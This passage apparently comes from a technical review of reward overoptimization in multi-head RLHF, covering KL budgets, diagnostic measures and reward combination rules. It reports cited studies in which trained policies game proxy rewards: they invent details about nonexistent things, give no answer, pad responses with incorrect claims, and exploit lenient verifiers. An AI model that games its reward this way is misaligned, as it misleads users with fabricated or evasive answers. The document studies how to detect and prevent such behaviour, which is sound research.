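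The proxies varied in size, while the policy and the amount of training data stayed the same. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and only $\beta$ changed. In both cases $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. More training data also improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients showed no clear trend.

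### How large a KL budget the data can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons $M$ used to train its proxy. It models the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that a fraction $p$ of these responses are relevant to any given prompt.

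Two limits follow. With a budget of $K$ nats, a policy can do about as well as someone picking the best of $e^K$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. The data impose the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. The gain $\Delta$ therefore satisfies

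$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses improvements that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If $p$ were 0.01, 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of around 8 nats, and ten times as many would raise it by only 2.3 nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real data set, so the rule is more useful for scaling a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

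Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with $n$ up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest mean gold score at any $n$ and fitted four possible relations between that peak and $M$. These are the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels:

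| Peak gold gain grows in line with | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The strongly diminishing returns are clear, but ten proxies are too few to tell whether $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$ fits better. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, $\log M$ fitted slightly better at this proxy size. For larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

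Support for the budget rule is indirect. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, although they did test a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The theoretical ceiling flattens but never falls, because in their proofs the proxy score of a response is its expected gold score given the data, and a higher proxy score therefore never means a lower expected gold score. Real reward models have no such guarantee, so exceeding the budget may do harm as well as waste effort.

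### A late fall in a 2026 training run

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using judges that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used its labels on other story pairs to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges answered immediately, and others, called Thinking judges, wrote out their reasoning first.

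Raychev and colleagues trained the policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the proxy judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. Every 10 steps, they collected stories from the policy and converted pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

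In one run, the policy and its Thinking judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two evaluators use separate scales, so only the changes in rating are comparable. Given a story from each step, the proxy would choose the later one about 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator would choose the earlier one about 85% of the time.

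Across eight matched configurations, policies trained by Thinking judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by judges that answered immediately. Yet the Thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed set of stories, so a head's accuracy before training seems to be a poor guide to the shape of its policy's curve. Each curve comes from a single run, and the gold evaluator was itself an immediate-answer judge, so it may share preferences with the judges that did better. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups, it preferred the story from the immediate-answer group in 42, which is inconclusive.

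Larger policies also peaked sooner under Thinking judges. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This may be because KL divergence grew faster per step in the larger policy, not because large policies overoptimize more readily. In the 2022 study, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The 2026 data can't be used to test this explanation, because the surviving KL values had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways that Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct. Some of the values are even negative, and the researchers warn readers not to use them to set a KL budget.

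### How a KL curve can mislead

A policy can seem to resist overoptimization because it learned slowly. Suppose two combination rules produce the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, the invented one with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, but the policy moves half as fast under the second rule. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so when the first policy has reached 80 nats, the second has reached only 20, where the gold score peaks. Their gains in gold score are then 1.1 and 1.8. An experimenter who stops both runs at this step would report that the second rule resists overoptimization, although its policy would have declined just as far with twice as many steps.

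Strong regularization can create the same impression. In DPO, a coefficient (also written $\beta$, but unrelated to the one in the curves) controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. Raychev and colleagues tried five values. The gold rating peaked at 1122 with the weakest setting and at 357 with the strongest, within the part of that run for which KL values are still available. The strongly regularized policy avoided overoptimization mainly because it improved very little.

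Comparing runs at equal KL removes the effect of speed, but only when they use the same optimizer. Best-of-n sampling selects among responses that the starting policy already produces, so nearly all of its divergence goes towards a higher proxy score. Reinforcement learning also makes changes unrelated to reward, such as a drift in phrasing, which add to the divergence without affecting either score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. A best-of-n result at 5 nats therefore gives little indication of how a GRPO policy will behave at 5 nats under the same combination rule.

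The two methods look much more alike when the horizontal axis is the proxy score. That axis is a reasonable alternative for a single proxy, but it doesn't work for comparing combination rules. Each rule defines its own proxy reward, so a score of 1.5 under the mean isn't equivalent to 1.5 under the minimum.

Even with one optimizer, moving the policy in some directions is more likely to cause overoptimization than moving it in others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares ordinary KL penalties with a method that keeps the policy among responses similar to those the reward model can score reliably. Policies trained with KL penalties overoptimized at smaller divergences than the other method reached without overoptimizing.

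In extreme cases, a small KL divergence gives no protection against overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* examines proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose a worthless response has a starting probability of $e^{-50}$ and the proxy overrates it by 10,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% increases the KL divergence by only about 0.44 nats but adds 100 points to the average proxy reward. The gold score barely changes, because the other 99% of responses stay the same. A head whose scores stay between 0 and 1 can't make errors this large, which is a good reason to bound each head's score before combining it with the others.

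### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty in the reward, the policy stops moving away from the initial policy when moving further would increase the penalty more than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence reached. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. At a given KL, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the proxy–gold gap was wider.

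Lambert writes instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which would mean that the penalty changes the curve and doesn't just stop the policy earlier along it. The 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues contradicts this for its own set-up, but they caution that their finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. An experimenter can check by training with two penalty strengths under each combination rule. If the gold curves for the two strengths match over the KL range they share, the penalty is acting as a stopping rule. If they differ, a comparison between combination rules has to use the same penalty strength throughout or be repeated at several strengths.

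Tracing a curve from many checkpoints of each run is safer than joining the end points of runs with different KL penalties, because with one run per penalty, a random seed that happens to score well can look like a peak. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) includes a plot that joins end points. Its reward score does not rise or fall steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes partly to noise in training.

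### Which number to report

Comparing rules usually means reducing each curve to one or two numbers, and the choice can decide the winner. Here are invented gold scores for two rules, both starting from 0.30:

| KL divergence (nats) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Minimum rule | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The mean rule has a higher peak gold score than the minimum rule, 0.65 compared with 0.58. It also scores higher at a fixed KL budget of 10 nats, but at 20 nats the minimum rule scores higher, 0.58 compared with 0.55. Between the peak and 40 nats, the gold score falls by 0.30 under the mean rule and by 0.04 under the minimum rule.

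Peak gold is the best result a developer could get by stopping optimization at exactly the right point. Most developers can't find that point because they don't have gold scores. The highest of many noisy measurements is also likely to overestimate the true peak, so it is better to locate the peak on one set of prompts and measure its height on another. If the curve is still rising when the run ends, the peak hasn't been observed, and the last point is only a lower bound on it.

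The fall after the peak indicates how much gold score is lost by training for too long. It is a poor measure of quality on its own, because a rule that kept the gold score at 0.30 throughout would have a fall of zero and rank above both rules in the table.

Gold reward at a fixed KL reflects the position of a developer who sets a KL budget in advance, and it is usually the best basis for the main comparison. The experimenter should choose the budget before seeing the gold curves, because in this example choosing it afterwards would let them pick the winner. Two or three budgets are better than one. If the policy never reaches the largest budget under some rule, the experimenter should leave that entry blank rather than extrapolate from the fitted curve.

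Rankings can reverse just as easily in real runs. Raychev and colleagues compared the Thinking judge from the run described above with the same model before its training as a judge. The trained judge's policy had the higher gold peak, 803 against 542. It still led by 577 to 414 at step 450 but trailed by 501 to 542 at step 460, so stopping training ten steps earlier would have reversed a comparison based on the final checkpoint. Partly for this reason, they also report the average of each run's five highest-rated checkpoints, which is steadier than a single peak but still uses gold scores to select the checkpoints. Averaging all the checkpoints within a narrow KL range chosen in advance would reduce the noise without selecting on gold scores.

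## How can one tell which head is being exploited?

Suppose a policy trains on the average score of two reward heads, and each head has its own gold evaluator. The invented scores below are changes since the start of training, in standard deviations. The overall gold score averages the two per-head gold scores.

| | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Change in gap | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
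| Head B | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The capture index comes from Wang, Du and colleagues, who use it for the share of a proxy gain that has no matching gold gain:

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}$$

At 0 the whole proxy gain is real, at 1 none of it is, and above 1 the gold score has fallen.

Only head B needs repair here. The bottom row would be the same if each head had gained 0.6 on proxy and nothing on gold, but then both would need repair.

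Under the mean rule, the gap in the average reward is the average of the two heads' gaps, so the experimenter can trace all of it to head B. The capture index instead weights each head by its proxy gain, which gives (0.2 × 0 + 1.0 × 1.2) / 1.2 = 1.0. Neither calculation works under the minimum rule, because the head that sets the reward changes from one response to the next.

Unlike the gap, the index is also unreliable when the proxy gain is small. An error of 0.1 in the gold gain would change head A's index by 0.5 but head B's by only 0.1. Wang and colleagues compute the index only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 standard deviations, which would rule out head A.

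If a head's proxy and gold scores fall together, the head is accurate and the policy is accepting a lower score on it to gain reward from other heads. This happened with the correctness head of the five-head agent in *What Broke & Why*, so repairing that head wouldn't have helped.

### Measures for a single head

| Measure | What it captures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy–gold gap | How far the head overrates responses | A gold score for that head, on the same scale |
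| Overclaim fraction | Criteria that the proxy accepts and the gold evaluator rejects | Yes-or-no verdicts from both |
| Exploitation rate | Share of newly credited criteria that reference judges reject | Verdicts on the same prompts at successive checkpoints |
| Rolling correlation | Whether proxy and gold scores still rise and fall together | A gold score for every response in a recent window |

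The change in the gap is more informative than its size. Wang and colleagues found that, even before any optimization, reward models overrated responses from their own model family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations compared with reward models from other families. For a similar reason, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) never interpret the size of the gap in *Rubric Dropout*. They look for a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises, which a constant bias in either judge can't produce. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could still produce this pattern.

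The overclaim fraction, also from Yang and colleagues, can reveal errors that cancel out in the gap. If all criteria count equally, the gap is the fraction of criteria that the proxy wrongly accepts minus the fraction that it wrongly rejects. A proxy that wrongly accepts 12% and wrongly rejects 10% has a gap of only 2 points, even though the policy has many errors to exploit.

To compute the exploitation rate, let $N_k = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and $J_k = 1$ if every reference judge rejects it. With criterion weights $w_k$, and sums over all prompts and criteria,

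$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Responses vary between checkpoints even if the policy has stopped learning, so some new credits occur by chance. A judge that often accepts bad answers will therefore have a high exploitation rate from the start, so a rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than a high rate.

### A legal model that stopped answering

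In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk tested the rolling correlation on a weighted sum of three heads, which counted legal citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). They standardized each count and capped it at three standard deviations. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

At the end of training, the correlation between proxy and true reward over a window of 128 was −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero given a sampling error of about 0.09. But the correlation had been near zero for most of the run, because citations, jargon and length never had much to do with correctness. The measure would be more useful for a head that starts out accurate and becomes less so, since the correlation would then fall visibly.

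Sahoo and Shenk also computed a "Regret Gap", the proxy gain minus a rescaled true gain, which ended at 1.097. They fitted the scaling constant on the first 10% of training, assuming that proxy and true reward moved together during that period. But accuracy on held-out questions was already falling by then, so the constant is doubtful.

Accuracy on the 320 evaluation questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, almost entirely because the policy stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the responses with such an answer, accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 65.7% after, but the second figure is based on only about 35 responses.

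The answers may simply have been cut off. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and generation stopped at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training, up from 136 near the start. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish truncation from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. Evaluating the same policy with a higher token limit would settle the question.

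The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of each head's contribution to the reward. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so the increase from 107 to 193 words added about 0.4. The total proxy reward rose by about 1.4 between step 15 and the second half of training, so citations and jargon must account for most of the gain. Yet length is the most likely cause of the missing answers. Ranking heads by how much reward they contribute would have identified the wrong heads, although citations and jargon also take up tokens and so may have played a part. A run without the length head would have been a much better test.

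One of their diagnostics, a score for how lawyerly a response looked, failed. They built it from the same three features as the reward, and length dominated it. After training, the score averaged 0.98 out of 1 and could no longer distinguish between responses. A diagnostic has to use information that the training reward doesn't.

### Four ways to attribute a failure

The most direct method is to use a separate gold evaluator for each head, which requires no additional training runs. The experimenter can apply the evaluators afterwards to stored responses and see which heads overrate them. This method does not reveal which feature of the text a head overrates. Each evaluator must also be better than its head at that particular judgement, and a large general-purpose reward model may be no better at judging tone than a small specialized one.

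Removing one head and retraining tests whether that head causes the damage. If the gold score improves without it, the head was doing harm. *Atlas* (2026) includes such a test on a system that learns to route questions among language models and tools. Removing the reward for choosing a suitable model lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 56.3%, and accuracy on each of two mathematics competitions by 6.6 points, so that head was helping.

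Removing one head at a time can miss a flaw that two heads share. Suppose a tone head and a completeness head both overrate long responses. If the experimenter removes either one, the other still rewards length, so the gold score hardly improves and the experimenter wrongly concludes that neither is being exploited.

Training on one head alone would expose both of them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts with only a format reward. Its reward increased 4.7-fold but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. The accuracy gain per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account. However, a head may do less damage when combined with others. For example, a correctness head penalizes well-formatted wrong answers, so a format head that is useless by itself may be harmless alongside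 it.

Both retraining methods require many training runs. With three heads and three random seeds, removing each head in turn takes 12 runs, including those with all the heads, and training on each head alone takes another 9.

The approach that takes the least work is to edit a behaviour out of existing responses and score them again. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of an error that this can expose. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

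To find out how common such errors were, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion while leaving generic statements in place. As a control, it made a second version of each response without the generic statements but with the required content. These are the shares of credited criteria that kept their credit after the edit:

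| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge would withdraw nearly all credit in the first column. The control measures how often an edit changes a verdict by accident, which was 5% to 7% of cases. Deleting the required content changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts only 11 percentage points more often than that. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look less reliable than they are.

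Editing responses shows which behaviours a head rewards but does not show which of them the policy has learned in training, so the experimenter should repeat the test on responses from several checkpoints. The test also covers only the behaviours that someone thought to remove.

### Weak and strong verifiers in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al.) separates two causes of failure. The verifier, the language model that checks the response against the rubric, may credit criteria the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

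Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used only for evaluation, judged the same responses by the same criteria. They counted a new credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it, so they describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds.

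| Run | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak verifier | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two in three newly credited criteria were false. The false share followed the same pattern in that setting for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run.

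A policy with a high exploitation rate could still be better than it was before training. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379, then slipped to 0.360. The score on HealthBench, which the policies did not train on here, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but their published scores imply 19%. With the strong verifier, the policy finished at 0.316.

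Compared with about 3,200 human expert verdicts per field, the panel members' verdicts scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. The panel may therefore have been wrong when it rejected a credit from the strong verifier. The results for the weak verifier are more convincing, because the exploitation rate rose during training and HealthBench scores fell.

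Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 34.6%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the response had said it. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, such as a response on the right topic that never made the required claim.

The weak verifier produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of false credit occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that rewriting the criteria, for instance by splitting those with two requirements, could help with either verifier. However, language models classified the false credits, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also on the panel.

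### A warning without a gold evaluator

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a diagnostic that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable those responses were with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

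$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy without the rubric becomes more like the same policy with the rubric, which is the goal of training.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

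The method depends on the policy writing good responses when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this for the runs with weak verifiers. In medicine, the panel scored the responses written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, at least 0.45 above the policy's ordinary responses. The diagnostic doesn't identify which criterion is at fault, so it is more useful for deciding when to stop training than for repairing a reward.

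### When the missing head is the problem

Even with the strong verifier, the medical policy got worse by another standard. When the panel compared responses using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

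| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics left out. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric.

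Per-head gold scores can't detect this failure. Even if each criterion is judged perfectly, its score could rise because the policy really is including more of the required content. Detecting the failure requires an overall evaluator that doesn't use the rubric.

The judges' preference for the untrained policy was strong partly because they were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The trained policy scored higher on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The evidence that training made responses longer and less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse overall.

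### Equally accurate reward models, different exploits

A policy can learn opposite habits depending on which of two equally accurate heads it is trained against. Wang and colleagues trained policies against one reward model at a time, so their results show the effect of each head on its own. They used a small policy, a proxy reward model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model from each of two families, Qwen and Llama. Both proxies picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs, and the two gold models' scores had a correlation of 0.925.

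Each combination of policy and proxy had three training runs of 600 steps. Wang and colleagues then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist, and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 83% | 10% |
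| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy gave them to signs of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look up the answer. Neither could check facts. The starting policies already invented details most of the time, so the Llama proxy changed their behaviour much more than the Qwen proxy did. The capture index doesn't show these differences, because it is nearly the same for the two proxies. It differs mainly between the policies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the Llama policy's weaker starting point.

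The index also depends heavily on when it is measured. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, the Qwen policy had an index of 0.14 with the Qwen proxy and −0.14 with the Llama proxy, so in the second case the gold score had risen faster than the proxy score. By step 600, the policies had reached KL divergences of 112 to 261 nats. Capture indices are therefore comparable only at the same KL divergence.

The gold score levelled off but did not collapse. In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across the main runs, the gold score fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

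Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, but their evidence is weak. A run with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations of gold score after its peak, while runs with 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007. But that 0.067 loss is within the range for the main runs, which used a coefficient of 0.005. In simulations with no true loss, their measure still showed a loss of about 0.02.

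To find out which text features accounted for the growing proxy–gold gap, they wrote eight rules that each removed one behaviour and left the rest of the response unchanged. Formatting accounted for 35% of the growth with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, but at most 4% with the Llama proxy. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% with the Llama proxy. Together, the eight behaviours accounted for between 6% and 30%. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, although this overlaps with formatting. At least half of the growth therefore came from something else, probably including the invented details and the unhelpful replies.

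A best-of-n test of each head before training can miss exploits that the policy develops later. When Wang and colleagues selected among 256 responses from the starting policy, formatting contributed nothing to the gap. In the Qwen run, its share was still negative at step 100 but reached 35% by step 600.

A large gap between proxy and gold scores for a behaviour doesn't mean that training will encourage it. When users suggested a wrong answer, responses that went along with it had gold scores 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than the others, but about the same proxy scores. The policies became no more likely to agree with users' mistakes, because doing so earned no extra reward. In contrast, on responses from the starting policies, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty. To predict which behaviours a head will encourage,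 the experimenter should compare the head's scores for responses with and without each behaviour, and use the gold scores to judge the harm.

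## What does each combination rule reward when one head is wrong?

A head that favours apologies affects the policy only through the combination rule, which determines how much reward an apology adds. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a standard result that links reward to behaviour when training includes a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$. The policy that maximizes the average reward $R$ minus the penalty is

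$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, if one response earns 0.2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises to $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its starting value. Real training only approximates this policy, but differences in combined reward still show which responses a rule favors.

### What one more point on a head is worth

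In this table, $R_k$ is the score of head $k$, $K$ is the number of heads, and $\bar R$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the heads' scores for one response. The last column gives the extra reward per point when head $k$'s score rises slightly and the other scores stay the same.

| Rule | Combined reward | Payment per point on head $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_k w_k R_k$ | $w_k$ |
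| Mean | $\bar R$ | $1/K$ |
| Minimum | $\min_k R_k$ | 1 if head $k$ is lowest, otherwise 0 |
| Mean minus variance | $\bar R - \lambda V$ | $\frac{1}{K}\big(1 - 2\lambda(R_k - \bar R)\big)$ |
| Log-sigmoid sum | $\sum_k \log \sigma(R_k - c_k)$ | $\sigma(c_k - R_k)$ |
| Product | $\prod_k R_k$ | Product of the other heads |
| Constraint | $R_0 + \sum_k \mu_k (R_k - \theta_k)$ | $\mu_k$, which changes during training |
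| Gate, with head 1 as primary | $R_1\,\dfrac{1 + g\sum_{k>1} R_k}{1 + g(K-1)}$ | For a secondary head, $\dfrac{gR_1}{1 + g(K-1)}$ |

A weighted sum rewards each extra point on a head equally, whatever the other heads score. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, a linear sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study of medical rubrics, explains why this matters even when the weights look sensible. It observes that a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated can earn the same reward, although the reminder is trivial for the policy to produce.

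Under the minimum rule, raising the lowest score raises the reward one-for-one, and raising any other score has no effect. If two heads tie for lowest, both scores have to rise before the reward does.

Coste and colleagues also tested the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which lowers the reward when same-target heads disagree. A small overestimate by one head still raises the combined reward, but a large one lowers it. Suppose two of three heads give a response its true score and the third overrates it by $e$. The mean rises by $e/3$ and the variance is $2e^2/9$, so the error adds $e/3 - 2\lambda e^2/9$ to the reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments, errors below 3 points raise the reward. The largest increase is 0.25, from an error of 1.5 points.

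The variance penalty can also discourage real improvements, because raising a head's score lowers the reward once that score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. That makes sense when the heads estimate the same quantity, but when they measure different qualities, an answer can score much higher on correctness than on brevity without either head being wrong.

### Sums that behave like "and"

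Wang, Nagpal and colleagues wanted a sum that favours responses that are good on every property the heads score. They call a response good on a property if a judge would prefer it to a reference response with score $c_k$, which has probability $\sigma(R_k - c_k)$ under the Bradley–Terry model. If the judgements of different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on every property is the product of these terms. The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of that product, so the exponential formula above weights each response by its probability of being good on every property, raised to the power $1/\gamma$.

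In their two-head example, a balanced response beats the reference with probability 0.90 on each head, and a lopsided one with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Relative to the references, the raw scores add up to about 4.4 for both responses, so the ordinary sum cannot distinguish them. The joint probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the transformed scores makes the balanced response about 1.8 times more likely relative to the lopsided one.

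The transformation also reduces the reward for raising scores that are already high. Raising a response's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the response about 10 times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. This limits how much a head can add by overrating a response. An error of any size can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 points, if the response's true score equals the reference, but up to 3.05 points if the true score is 3 points below it.

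The choice of reference therefore matters. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores and used canned refusals as the harmlessness reference. If the reference is too high, the transformed score is almost linear for nearly all responses, and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. The independence assumption also suits heads with different targets better. If three heads all estimate overall preference, a response that is good by one standard is good by all three, and multiplying the probabilities counts the same judgement three times.

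*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* multiplies the yes-or-no criteria within each group, so a group counts only if all its criteria hold. The reward is the weighted share of groups that count. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with the probability of meeting one criterion at a rate equal to the group's weight times the probability of meeting all the others in the group. In a group of three, that rate is 81% of the weight if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, and 1% if it meets each 10% of the time. The reward is still summed across groups, so a policy can fail one group and make up the reward in others.

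If the judge for one criterion in such a group accepts everything, the policy still has to meet the other criteria to get the reward. If that judge rejects everything, the group gives no reward, and the policy has no incentive to meet any of the criteria.

### Weights that change during training

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replace fixed weights with targets. In the basic form of their method, the policy maximizes a task reward $R_0$ while keeping the average score $v_k$ of each other head at or above a threshold $\theta_k$. The multiplier $\mu_k$ acts as that head's weight, and the training algorithm adjusts it with a step size $\eta$:

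$$\mu_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_k + \eta(\theta_k - v_k)\big)$$

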